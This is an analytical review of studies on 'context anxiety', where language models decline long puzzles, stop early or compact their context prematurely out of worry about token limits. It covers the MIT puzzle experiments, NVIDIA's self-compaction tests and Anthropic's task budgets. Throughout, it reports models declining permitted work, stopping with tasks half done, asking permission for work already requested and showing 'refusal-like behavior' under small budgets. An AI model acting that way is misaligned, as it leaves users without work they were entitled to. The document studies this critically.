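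That could produce the whole pattern by itself. Shao and colleagues found that models' length estimates for long prompts cluster at a few values. A model that estimated every answer at 1,000 tokens would be 25 percent too high for an unfinished answer of 800 tokens and 20 percent too low for a complete one of 1,250. These errors are almost the same as the reported ones, even though the model gives both answers the same estimate. Ruling this out would require comparing anxious runs with other runs whose answers are the same length, and the Tower of Hanoi study reports no such comparison.

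Models also often miscount tokens when they aren't giving up on a task. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much the same method on 1,000 summaries written by three small models, giving each summary back to the model that wrote it and asking for its length in tokens. The errors grew with the length of the text. Inserting a true running count at the ends of sentences usually helped the models hit a target length. With Qwen3-8B, the average miss on summaries of government reports fell from 52 tokens to 23, though the smaller Qwen3-4B missed by slightly more than before.

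Even if the models had made the same 24 percent overestimate before starting, it would seldom have been enough to make them give up. They would have estimated about 16,500 tokens for a ten-disk solution that takes 13,299, still far below a limit of 60,000. Among the puzzles in the study, only the twelve-disk solution would have wrongly appeared too long, with its 53,235 tokens estimated at about 66,000. To give up on eight or ten disks for lack of room, a model would have to make a much larger error or greatly underestimate its limit. The models were not asked to estimate their limits.

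Researchers may learn more about how long a model expects its answer to be by examining its activations than by asking it. Merzouk and colleagues used a model's activations to predict the remaining length of its answer. The prediction rose by over 70 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider. Adding the direction used for the prediction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B made its answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. A similar reading taken just before a model declined a puzzle would be better evidence of what it expected than a number it gave afterwards. Merzouk and colleagues worked with much shorter texts, though, so the method might not extend to solutions with thousands of moves.

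### What the regression compares

Harder puzzles produce both more worry and more failures, so a simple comparison of anxious and other runs would exaggerate the effect of worry. Igbinedion and colleagues dealt with this by fitting the equation

accuracy = constant + *β* × worry + model effect + disk effect + error,

where worry is 1 if the judge found it and 0 otherwise. The model effect allows for some models being better than others, and the disk effect for some puzzles being harder. The coefficient *β* is the difference in accuracy that remains.

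In an invented example, one model makes 30 runs at eight disks. Of these, 10 include expressions of worry, and 3 of those succeed (30 percent). Of the other 20, 9 succeed (45 percent), so the gap is 15 points. The regression in effect averages such gaps over all the models and sizes. Its estimate is that accuracy is 15.3 points lower in runs with worry. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with a gap of roughly 10 to 20 points.

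The gap is an association and doesn't show that worry caused the failures. A model that declines to list the moves for any reason has failed by the rules of the task. If it had lost track of the disks and objected to the length as a way out, the difficulty caused the worry. The model and disk effects can't remove this problem, because two runs of the same model on the same size of puzzle can differ by chance, and the worse run may produce both the remark and the wrong answer. The equation also leaves out the token ratio, so it doesn't test whether misestimating the length leads to failure.

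In a second regression, covering the 1,007 correct answers, those that expressed worry were about 2,300 tokens (54 percent) longer than those that didn't. The researchers interpret this as pressure making the models less efficient. But every correct solution to a puzzle of a given size contains at least the same minimum list of moves, so most of the extra tokens were probably in the reasoning. Longer reasoning has more places for a remark about length to appear, and a model that has already written a lot has more reason to make one. The extra length could therefore just as easily have led to the worry.

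An experiment could test whether the models give up because they misjudge how much room they have. A random half of the prompts would state the true output limit and the number of tokens the full answer needs. If the models then completed more of the eight- and ten-disk puzzles, a mistaken belief about room had been stopping them. If they still declined, they were more likely unwilling or unable to carry out so many steps.

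### A second puzzle with short answers

The researchers repeated the study with a path-finding task. The model saw a square grid with some blocked cells and had to give the shortest route from one corner area to the opposite one. Grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 12 × 12, with 30 at each size. Runs with worry were again less accurate, but the researchers did not adjust this comparison for the size of the grid or the model.

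On the grids, correct answers with worry were shorter than those without, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi they were 54 percent longer. The increase in length may therefore be specific to that puzzle, although the paper describes the grid results as mirroring the earlier ones.

The grids are also a poor test of long output. The researchers estimate that the answer for a 12 × 12 grid takes about 6,900 tokens, because they assume that the model redraws the whole grid after every move. But their prompt asks only for lines such as "Move UP", and 24 of those would take perhaps 100 tokens. Any concern about fitting such an answer into 60,000 tokens was plainly mistaken, unless the judge, whose prompt was written for the Tower of Hanoi, flagged a concern that the model hadn't expressed.

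### Training a model on reasoning without worry

Goedecke guessed in 2025 that fine-tuning, which is additional training on chosen examples, could make a model persist with a long algorithm. Igbinedion and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They collected solutions from this model and several stronger ones, and kept only the correct solutions with no detected worry. They then trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final lists of moves, so that it would learn an approach instead of memorizing solutions.

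For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model in the same way and on the same amount of data, but drew that data from all the correct solutions, including those with worry. To test whether the training carried over to new sizes, they trained on even numbers of disks and tested on three, five and seven. They also tested the model on grids, which were not in the training data.

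| Puzzle | Before training | Trained on solutions without worry | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on solutions without worry clearly reduced the worry. The judge detected it in 12 percent of five-disk runs, down from 28 percent, and in 34 percent of seven-disk runs, down from 63 percent. The 63 percent rate before training is high even allowing for false alarms, and it is some of the study's best evidence that models worry without cause, because a seven-disk answer takes only about 1,650 tokens at 13 per move.

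Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi hardly changed. These percentages match results out of 30, so correct answers rose from 23 to 25 at five disks and from one to two at seven. If worry had been the main obstacle at seven disks, cutting it nearly in half should have produced more than one extra success. The trained model did reason for longer, writing up to 38,000 tokens even when it got the answer wrong. This suggests that much of what the training removed was early quitting on puzzles the model could not solve. Some of the change may also be in wording, since a model trained on text without remarks about length will make fewer of them whether or not it behaves differently.

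The comparison with the second copy is more favourable to the researchers. The copy trained on all correct solutions got only 14 of the 30 five-disk puzzles right, while the copy trained on solutions without worry got 25. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, filtering out worry could also have changed the length, difficulty and style of the training examples, because solutions with worry tend to be longer and to come from harder puzzles, and some of the stronger models produce more of them than others. A fairer control would match the two training sets on those features.

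On 5 × 5 grids the filter mattered much less. The copy trained on solutions without worry went from one correct answer to nine, and the copy trained on all correct solutions went from one to seven. Most of that gain came from training on worked solutions to a different puzzle, whether or not those solutions contained worry.

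## NVIDIA's test of models that decide when to shorten their own context

In November 2026, Devoto and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA tested agents that could decide when to make room in their context by compacting their own history, which models in the MIT puzzles could not do. The agents could also see how full their context was, which makes the study a better test of whether models act early because they misjudge the space left.

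### Two ways to manage a history

The researchers used NOOA, an NVIDIA harness in which the model acts by writing Python code. The model can also use this code to inspect and manage its event history, the record of its tool calls and their results. To shorten its context, the model picks a range of events, such as 3 to 17, and replaces them with a summary it writes. The harness archives the originals, and the model can retrieve any of them by number.

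Devoto and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the harness decides. In the harness-driven runs, once the history filled 80 percent of the token budget, the harness summarized it but kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. In the model-driven runs, the model had a live indicator of how much of the budget it had used, similar to the countdowns some companies offer in their products. The prompt told it to consider compacting only once usage reached 85 percent, and the harness added a warning when the context neared the limit.

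The harness enforced budgets ranging from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. If a request was too long, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and after three failures it counted the run as a wrong answer. The indicator therefore measured usage against the true limit, unlike the notice in Cognition's remedy.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They worked on two benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about the receipts and spending of the US federal government, which an agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine-learning competitions, in which the agent writes code, runs experiments and submits predictions.

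Letting the model decide when to shorten its context helped most with tight budgets. With 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56 percent of the OfficeQA questions correctly, compared with 21 percent when the harness decided. Kimi K3 gained less, going from 41 to 43 percent at that budget and from 52 to 57 percent with 64,000 tokens. On MLE-bench Lite, the gains were small and appeared only at the tightest budgets.

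The harness's rule may explain part of GPT's large gain. If the ten most recent events averaged 2,500 tokens, they would take up 25,000 of the 25,600 tokens in the window when a 32,000-token budget is 80 percent full, so summarizing the rest would free hardly any space. A model that chooses its own range can instead shorten a long document as soon as it has found the figure it needs.

### When the models compacted

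The researchers recorded how full the budget was when a model first compacted its context in each task, then took the median across tasks. When told to wait until the budget was 85 percent full, most models first compacted near that point. The researchers then removed the instruction.

| Model | Budget | Median first compaction with the instruction | Without it | Approximate tokens in use without it |
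|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128K | About 84% | 29% | 37,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256K | 83% | 40% | 102,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128K | Almost never compacted | 16% | 20,000 |

Kimi K3 typically started compacting with about 91,000 tokens still free, and Opus 5.5 with more than 107,000. GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive to the change. Devoto and colleagues suggest this may reflect its training.

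The medians may exaggerate how much the timing changed within any one task, because they may not cover the same tasks. A task that fills only half the budget never reaches 85 percent. With the instruction, the model would probably finish it without compacting, so the task would not count toward the median. Without the instruction, the model might compact during the same task, at less than 50 percent. Some of the drop could therefore come from compactions in tasks that needed none. Those compactions would still be unnecessary work, but they differ from doing a necessary compaction earlier.

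### What the usage indicator rules out

Devoto and colleagues describe removing only the timing instruction, so the indicator presumably stayed on, although they don't say so explicitly. If it did, Kimi K3 compacted its context despite having a correct figure showing that most of its budget was free. In that case, missing information about the remaining space can't explain the compaction, although the model may have disregarded the figure.

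The runs with the instruction suggest that the models could use the indicator. Told to wait until 85 percent, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro first compacted at medians of 84 and 83 percent, which would be hard to do by guessing from the length of the history. The researchers do not give the percentage at which the warning near the limit appeared, so it may have prompted some of these compactions.

The study therefore differs from Cognition's report, in which Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its remaining tokens. Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety" and cite an MIT definition, but the study fits that definition poorly because it involves a mistaken worry about token limits. Under the working definition, summarizing at 29 percent counts as context anxiety only if context seemed to be running out, and an accurate indicator would have shown that it wasn't.

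Kimi K3 might also have 91,000 tokens free but still have to search documents totalling 200,000 tokens. Compacting early could then be a precaution, especially if the agent has just finished with a long document. The prompt may also have encouraged early compacting. A model given compacting tools but no advice on when to use them could reasonably infer that the developer wants it to use them often.

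The models may also be responding to the length of the history in tokens more than to the percentage. Comparing the same model at different budgets would help show which matters more. With a budget of 512,000 tokens, a model that always compacts at 29 percent would start at about 148,000 tokens, while one that usually compacts at 37,000 tokens would start at 7 percent. The figures in the table come from different models at different budgets, so they can't be used to tell which pattern is correct.

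### After a warning at 64,000 tokens

In runs with a budget of 64,000 tokens, the researchers also followed each model from its first warning until it either compacted or gave an answer that the harness accepted. Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave an answer. The other three mostly compacted and carried on. GPT-6.1 Sol read the documentation for the compaction tools first in 69 percent of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro inspected its history first in 46 percent, and Kimi K3 compacted straight away in 49 percent.

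When warned that little room remained, Opus 5.5 could have made more with a single call and kept working. Answering instead was not necessarily a mistake, because on a research question it may already have had the evidence it needed. But its scores suggest that it sometimes stopped too soon. At small budgets, it did worse than when the harness compacted for it and let it continue. This evidence is indirect, because a model that never compacts also triggers the fallback that deletes the oldest events, and losing those could lower its scores even if it didn't stop early.

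Across all budgets, Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the other models. It could use the tools, since it compacted regularly once the timing instruction was removed. It may have interpreted that instruction, "only once usage reaches 85 percent", as a reason to avoid compacting altogether. At 85 percent, an agent with a 64,000-token budget has 9,600 tokens left, which one long document could use up. Finishing near a limit also resembles a habit Anthropic trained into Haiku 4.5, though nothing published shows that Opus 5.5 had similar training.

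One sentence in the prompt took Opus 5.5 from compacting very early to hardly compacting at all, so the early compaction was not a fixed habit that ignored the prompt. Training may still determine what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify the timing.

### Penalties for long runs as a possible cause

Devoto and colleagues suggest that models such as Kimi K3 compact their context early because penalties on long runs taught them to save tokens. This is a conjecture, since the researchers tested only finished models and could not vary the training.

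Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains the penalty from Moonshot's technical report. For each training problem, the developers estimated a token budget. On a simple problem with a checkable answer, a correct response normally earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response that went over the budget earned −1. The rewards for agent tasks were different in detail. For the simple case, the expected reward is

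expected reward = chance of a correct answer within budget − chance of going over budget.

Suppose a model has an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right. Stopping now has an expected reward of 0.60. Another round of checking would raise its chance of finishing correctly within the budget to 65 percent, but with a 10 percent chance of going over. Because going over scores −1, checking has an expected reward of 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so training favours stopping. If going over scored 0, the expected reward for checking would be 0.65, and training would favour checking. A wrong answer scores 0, so a model with no good answer also does better by submitting a wrong one than by going over budget.

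This could well teach a model to finish early, but it is less clear why it would teach a model to compact early. Writing a summary uses tokens, and shortening the history does not reduce the number already written. The effect depends on which tokens the developers count. In *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent loses reward for long successful runs, but only the tokens it writes itself count, not tool results. Under that rule, reading a huge document would add nothing to the agent's count, while summarizing it would. If Moonshot counted tokens in a similar way, its penalty would discourage compaction, but the penalty would encourage compaction if Moonshot counted the whole history each time the agent sent it to the model.

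*FrogNano* also targets the limit more directly, by halving the reward for an agent that solves its task but hits the maximum context length or another limit, such as time. Training of that kind would give an agent that can shorten its context a reason to keep it well below the maximum.

Other parts of Kimi K3's training are hard to reconcile with a simple habit of keeping context short. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a window of 1 million tokens and reinforcement learning on agent tasks at that scale. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the developers also trained the model in varied harnesses with different ways of managing context. It could have learned when to shorten its context from one of those harnesses. On the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, Moonshot's standard run compacts the history once it passes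 300,000 tokens, which is 30 percent of the full window and close to the 29 percent that NVIDIA measured. The match may be a coincidence, and Moonshot may not have used the same rule in training.

Length penalties are common, which makes the conjecture harder to test by comparing models. According to Raschka, DeepSeek V4 was also trained with them, with a smaller penalty and a longer context window for its highest effort setting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a related model whose token penalty is stronger at lower effort settings. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attempts that exhaust their budget receive no reward for correctness, and among equally correct solutions, shorter ones score higher. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both trained with length penalties, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have used them too, so the comparison shows little without a model known to lack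 them.

Kimi K3's effort settings offer a better test. Moonshot trained versions of the model with a generous token budget for maximum effort, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and combined the resulting nine models into one. Users select the effort level with an instruction in the prompt. If the penalty causes early compaction, Kimi K3 should compact earliest at low effort and latest at maximum effort. An experimenter could check this in NOOA without retraining the model, though the instruction itself might also affect when the model compacts.

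### Whether early compaction is a fault

Compacting early saves tokens because the agent resends a shorter history at every step. Suppose the history grows by 4,000 tokens per step and each compaction reduces it to 20,000. If the agent compacts at 102,000 tokens, or 80 percent of a 128,000-token budget, its history averages about 61,000 tokens, and it processes about 6.1 million tokens over 100 steps. If it compacts at 37,000, the average is 28,500 and the total is under 3 million. But it then writes about 24 summaries over those 100 steps instead of five, and each summary may lose details.

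Kimi K3's savings were of this kind. At a budget of 32,000 tokens, it processed 36 million input tokens when it managed its own context and 62 million when the harness did, with slightly better accuracy. These figures appear to come from the main runs, in which the model still had the instruction to wait, so the savings may come more from what it removed than from when it removed it. Processing fewer tokens also does not always lower the bill. When an agent edits its history, the software running the model normally has to reprocess everything after the edit, including text that has not changed. Devoto and colleagues built a prototype that reuses the unchanged text, which cut this processing by 4 to 15 percent per request.

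The loss in accuracy appeared at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, where Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than when the harness managed their context. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change, even though Opus 5.5 had the earliest median in the table.

Eight points on OfficeQA is about seven questions. If each side of the comparison were a single run with about 60 percent correct, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce an eight-point gap. The result is firmer than that because the researchers used the same questions on both sides and averaged repeated runs, and the gap appeared in two models. They still warn that small differences may not be significant with 90 questions and 22 competitions. A small budget also only approximates work that takes days.

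If the gap is real, the models' different ways of compacting may explain why only two of them suffered.

| Model | Median reduction in request size per compaction | Compactions whose originals the model later retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 times | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 times | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 times | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 times | 14% |

GPT-6.1 Sol removed the most context but retrieved the originals more often than the others. Opus 5.5 removed the least, although it compacted so rarely that its retrieval figure is unreliable. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro seldom retrieved the originals. If one of them reduced a table of tax receipts to "excise revenue rose in the 1950s" and a later step needed the exact amount for 1954, it would have to retrieve the table or guess. The researchers did not check whether lost details like this caused the two models' wrong answers.

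Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* that compacting early at a well-chosen moment can improve accuracy. They gave models a short rubric for deciding when to compact. At regular intervals, the harness prompted the model to check the rubric against its history and quote evidence for its decision. The model was supposed to compact if it had settled part of the problem or was nearing an answer, and to continue if it was in the middle of a derivation or stuck.

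On one web-research benchmark, three agents using the rubric usually compacted well before filling 30 percent of the window. The results below are for the model GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged over three such benchmarks of 150 questions each.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% | $0.13 |
| Compaction at 30% of the window | 41.5% | $0.05 |
| Model decides, with the rubric | 46.4% | $0.07 |
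| Model decides, without the rubric | 41.0% | Not reported |

The last row is the closest to NVIDIA's runs without the timing instruction. The model did about as well as a fixed rule when it could choose freely. The rubric added more than 5 points, at slightly higher cost than the fixed rule. This suggests that early compaction does harm only when the agent still needs the details it is about to discard. Li and colleagues also counted how answers changed when a small model summarized its work on mathematics problems at fixed intervals. Summarizing helped on balance, turning 1,486 wrong answers into right ones, but it also turned 1,009 right answers into wrong ones, which shows how much damage a badly timed summary can do.

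Stronger models may tolerate compaction better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) had the harness compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, or 16 to 38 percent of a million-token window. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had about the same accuracy at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lower thresholds on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. Its score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 even when the old context was saved to a file. An archive like NOOA's therefore does not guarantee that early compaction is harmless, even though every detail remains available.

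These thresholds are far above the 37,000 tokens at which Kimi K3 typically began compacting, so they don't show how much it loses by starting that early. codepointer reports that Kimi K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with none, which suggests that it works well with a long history and had little to gain from shortening a short one. For a developer using NOOA, the instruction to wait for 85 percent is an easy way to avoid that loss, but it seems to have stopped Opus 5.5 from compacting at all. A good next trial would replace the percentage with a rule based on the work, such as compacting a document once the agent has extracted the figures it needs, and compare the scores of all four models.

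## Token countdowns that developers set themselves

An indicator in the harness showed the agents in NVIDIA's experiment how full their context was. Anthropic's newer models no longer receive an automatic count, so a developer who wants them to see a countdown also has to supply it, either by setting a task budget or by writing the countdown into the prompt.

### What replaced the automatic notices

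By the end of June 2026, Anthropic's guide to context windows listed Opus 4.7 and later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as models that do not receive the automatic notices, and pointed developers to task budgets instead. Anthropic had launched task budgets in public beta alongside Opus 4.7 to guide the model's token use so that it can prioritize work over long runs. A later version of the guide added Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to the list. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also includes task budgets among that model's beta features. The table combines the late-2026 guides to context windows and task budgets.

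| Models | Automatic notices | Task budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | No | No |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 | No | In beta |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No | In beta |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | No | In beta |

The second row is uncertain because Anthropic's general prompting guide still lists Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 among the models that receive notices. If the context-window guide is right, those two models have neither kind of countdown.

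Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Its Fable 5 guide advises developers not to show the model how much context remains, but does not link this advice to the end of the notices. Anthropic presumably does not consider every countdown harmful, since it offers a new one, task budgets, for Fable 5. It may distinguish between a count of the space left in the window, which matters little if the harness compacts the context, and a token allowance that the developer wants the model to respect.

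Early stopping continued after the notices ended. The general prompting guide mentions "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a topic in the advice for Haiku 5.5, which gets no notices. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model sometimes announces its next step and then stops, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The suggested remedy includes the sentence "Do not stop because the context or session is long." Anthropic doesn't report how often the model stops because of length, and its requests for permission may have nothing to do with context.

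In the same guide, Anthropic also suggests stating Fable 5.1's output limit in the prompt and explaining that the reasoning counts toward it. At the highest effort settings, the model may draft a long document in its reasoning and then write it out again as the answer, which can exceed the limit. Anthropic reports that this instruction makes the reasoning much shorter on writing and coding requests.

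### How a task budget works

The developer sets the budget in the request settings, and Anthropic's minimum is 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's servers then insert a marker into the conversation that shows how many tokens remain, and they update it as the model writes and reads tool results. The API's responses do not include this figure, so a developer who wants to know what count the model received has to reconstruct it.

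The count covers the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its text. A harness resends the whole history with every request, but the server counts each item only once. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three requests while checking a software project for security problems. It writes 5,000 tokens in the first. In the second, it reads a result of 2,800 tokens and writes 4,000. In the third, it reads 1,200 and writes 6,000. The total is 19,000, which leaves 81,000.

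A budget applies to one turn, meaning everything the model does in response to one user message. The next message gets a fresh budget, but the countdown still includes text from earlier turns as long as that text stays in the context.

Compaction within a turn does not restore the budget. If Anthropic's servers compact the history, they still count the tokens used earlier in the turn. If the developer's own code compacts it, the server has no record of the deleted messages, so the developer has to send the server the number of tokens left. If the total is 128,000 tokens and the deleted messages used 45,000, that number is 83,000. The developer does not subtract the new summary, because the server counts it.

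Task budgets are advisory because they work only through what the model reads. Nothing outside the model stops it when the count reaches zero, and Anthropic says Claude may go over if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. Software outside the model does enforce the output limit and the context window. For a hard cap on cost, Anthropic recommends combining a task budget with an output limit. But the output limit applies to each response, so an agent that makes ten requests with a limit of 128,000 tokens could still write 1.28 million. A developer who needs a firm limit on the whole task therefore has to count tokens in the harness and have it end the loop.

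### A budget that runs out in a nearly empty window

Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 has to replace an outdated payment library in four modules of a ferry company's booking site. The model has a context window of 1 million tokens, and the developer has set a task budget of 60,000. These figures are invented and don't count the standing instructions.

| Step | Tokens written | Tokens read | Task budget left | Context window left |
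|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the project notes | 2,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 | 990,000 |
| 2. Update the first module | 6,000 | 9,000 | 35,000 | 975,000 |
| 3. Update the second module | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 960,000 |
| 4. Test both modules | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 946,000 |
| 5. Report what is done and what remains | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 940,000 |

The agent stops with half the modules updated and 94 percent of its window free. Anthropic designed task budgets to make the model finish this way, with a summary of its progress, instead of breaking off in the middle of an action. Someone who knew only the size of the window might mistake the early stop for severe context anxiety. Some hurrying is also part of the design. Reasoning counts against the budget, and according to Anthropic the model reasons less as the budget runs down.

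Cognition reported similar behaviour as a fault in 2025, but Devin's developers wanted the job finished and had left room for it, whereas the ferry company's developer has decided to use about 60,000 tokens. If the developer had copied that figure from a smaller job by mistake, the agent would behave the same way, and the fault would lie in the setting.

The user might now reply "Continue", which starts a new turn with another 60,000 tokens. But the 60,000 tokens from the first turn are still in the context and count toward the budget. Taken literally, Anthropic's guide implies that the countdown would show no tokens left before the model had done anything. Raising the total to 120,000 in the new request should leave 60,000 for the other two modules, but Anthropic's servers then can't reuse the text they cached under the old total.

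### When the budget is too small or the count is wrong

In a mid-2026 version of the guide, Anthropic warns that a budget clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that takes several hours, can cause "refusal-like behavior". The model may decline to start, cut the job down drastically, or stop early with a partial result. If developers see unexpected refusals after setting a budget, Anthropic advises them to raise it before looking for other causes.

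The model's decision to refuse is reasonable if the stated budget is a real limit. But the budget isn't enforced, so an agent that ignored it could have finished the job by using more tokens. Anthropic doesn't report how often these refusals happen, so it is unclear how small a budget has to be before they become common.

Anthropic suggests choosing a budget by running typical tasks without one and recording how many tokens each uses. A developer can then start from the 99th percentile, the amount that covers 99 tasks out of 100. A budget of that size would mainly limit the rare task that uses far more tokens than usual.

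A harness can also make the budget look smaller than it is by causing the same tokens to be counted twice. Suppose the ferry agent has used 20,000 of its 60,000 tokens. The harness resends the full history and also sets the remaining budget to 40,000. The server then subtracts the 20,000 tokens in the history again, so the model sees 20,000 remaining instead of 40,000. Once the agent had used 30,000 tokens, the model would see zero, even though half the budget was left. Anthropic warns that this kind of error makes Claude wrap up too early. A developer could easily blame the model, because the false figure never appears in the API's responses.

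### Countdowns that other developers have built

Anthropic does not support task budgets in Claude Code, so some users have built their own countdowns. The plugin *context-awareness*, which shares its name with Anthropic's feature, takes the usage percentage that Claude Code shows the user and inserts it into the text the model reads. One sample line gives the share of context used (32 percent), the average share used by a tool call (about 0.38 percent), and the number of calls remaining (about 179). The plugin adds a short update after every tenth tool call when usage is below 25 percent, and after every call once usage reaches 70 percent.

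The plugin also includes instructions for the model at each level. From 50 percent it should be concise, from 80 percent it should suggest a fresh session for substantial new work, and from 90 percent it should wrap up and avoid important decisions. If the model then hurries, a developer learns little about how it reacts to the countdown itself, because it has been instructed to do much of what Cognition complained about. The 80 percent notice also includes a warning that the model's judgement is probably getting worse, which confuses context rot with running out of space in the context window.

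The percentage is measured against the point where Claude Code compacts the history, so compaction is due at 100 percent. If that point were 165,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, an agent that had used 150,000 would be at 91 percent and under instructions to wrap up. On a model with automatic notices, Anthropic's servers would report 50,000 tokens remaining at the same moment. Neither figure includes the room that compaction will free.

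The plugin's developer says that a visible budget lets Claude plan instead of guess. As evidence, the developer cites a remark by Claude that the number of remaining tool calls guides its decisions. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the developer reports no comparison with the plugin switched off. The developer acknowledges that the estimate of remaining calls is unreliable just after a compaction, and that one large file can change it sharply.

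Bernstein, an orchestrator that manages coding agents, starts each message to an agent with a line about its budget. The sample in Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* shows 18,420 of 64,000 tokens left, $0.42 of $1.50, and step 7 of 30. Bernstein shuts down agents that exhaust their budget, so the shortage it reports is real. By default, once 20 percent or less remains, it gives the agent one last turn to save its work and write a summary.

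The developers argue that without a countdown, an agent will start one more file just before Bernstein shuts it down. They record how much budget is left when each agent finishes, and take low figures as proof that the agent is using the countdown. But Bernstein tells agents to take their last turn when 20 percent is left, so many would finish with little left even if they ignored the countdown. A fairer test would hide the countdown from half the agents and keep the 20 percent rule for all of them. Bernstein can also switch on Anthropic's task-budget beta for the Claude Code processes it starts, but this probably has no effect because Anthropic doesn't support the feature in Claude Code.

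Researchers use similar countdowns in experiments. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a model that directs other models receives an update each time it uses another tenth of its allowance. At nine-tenths, the harness adds the instruction "FINISH NOW". If the allowance runs out before the model finishes, the harness submits the latest output, even if an earlier one was better.

### Whether a visible counter improves the work

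The most detailed comparison is in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google and two universities. Agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question instead of a token limit. Half the runs used an ordinary agent. In the other half, a "Budget Tracker" showed the agent after each tool response how many calls it had used and how many remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs.

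| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but gains in all nine would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

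The tracker's visible count seems to have helped mainly by keeping agents from stopping too soon. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of only 14 of its 100 searches on BrowseComp. According to Liu and colleagues, the agents stopped with room left in their context windows because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck.

The team also varied the budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

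| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31 percent less. It cost 31 percent more than the ordinary agent with a limit of 10 and opened nearly twice as many pages. Some of its gain in accuracy therefore probably came from doing more work, though the ordinary agent with a limit of 30 did even more work and scored lower.

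The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers. The tracker also gave the agent guidelines for using tools at different budget levels, and each update included an instruction to make the best use of its resources. That wording alone might have encouraged the agent to continue. Another test counts against this explanation. Whenever an agent proposed an answer, the researchers told it that it still had budget and should search more. The ordinary agent improved and then levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving.

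*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) sets out a stricter design for coding agents with a token budget. The experiment separately varies whether the harness enforces a budget and whether the agent is told about it, and runs each task repeatedly. A placebo group works under the same enforced cap but receives a neutral sentence of equal length instead of the budget announcement. If agents solved more tasks with the announcement than with the neutral sentence, knowing the budget would have helped. If both groups improved equally over agents that received neither, the extra text would be the more likely cause. The researchers hypothesized that agents told about the cap would solve at least as many tasks and waste fewer tokens.

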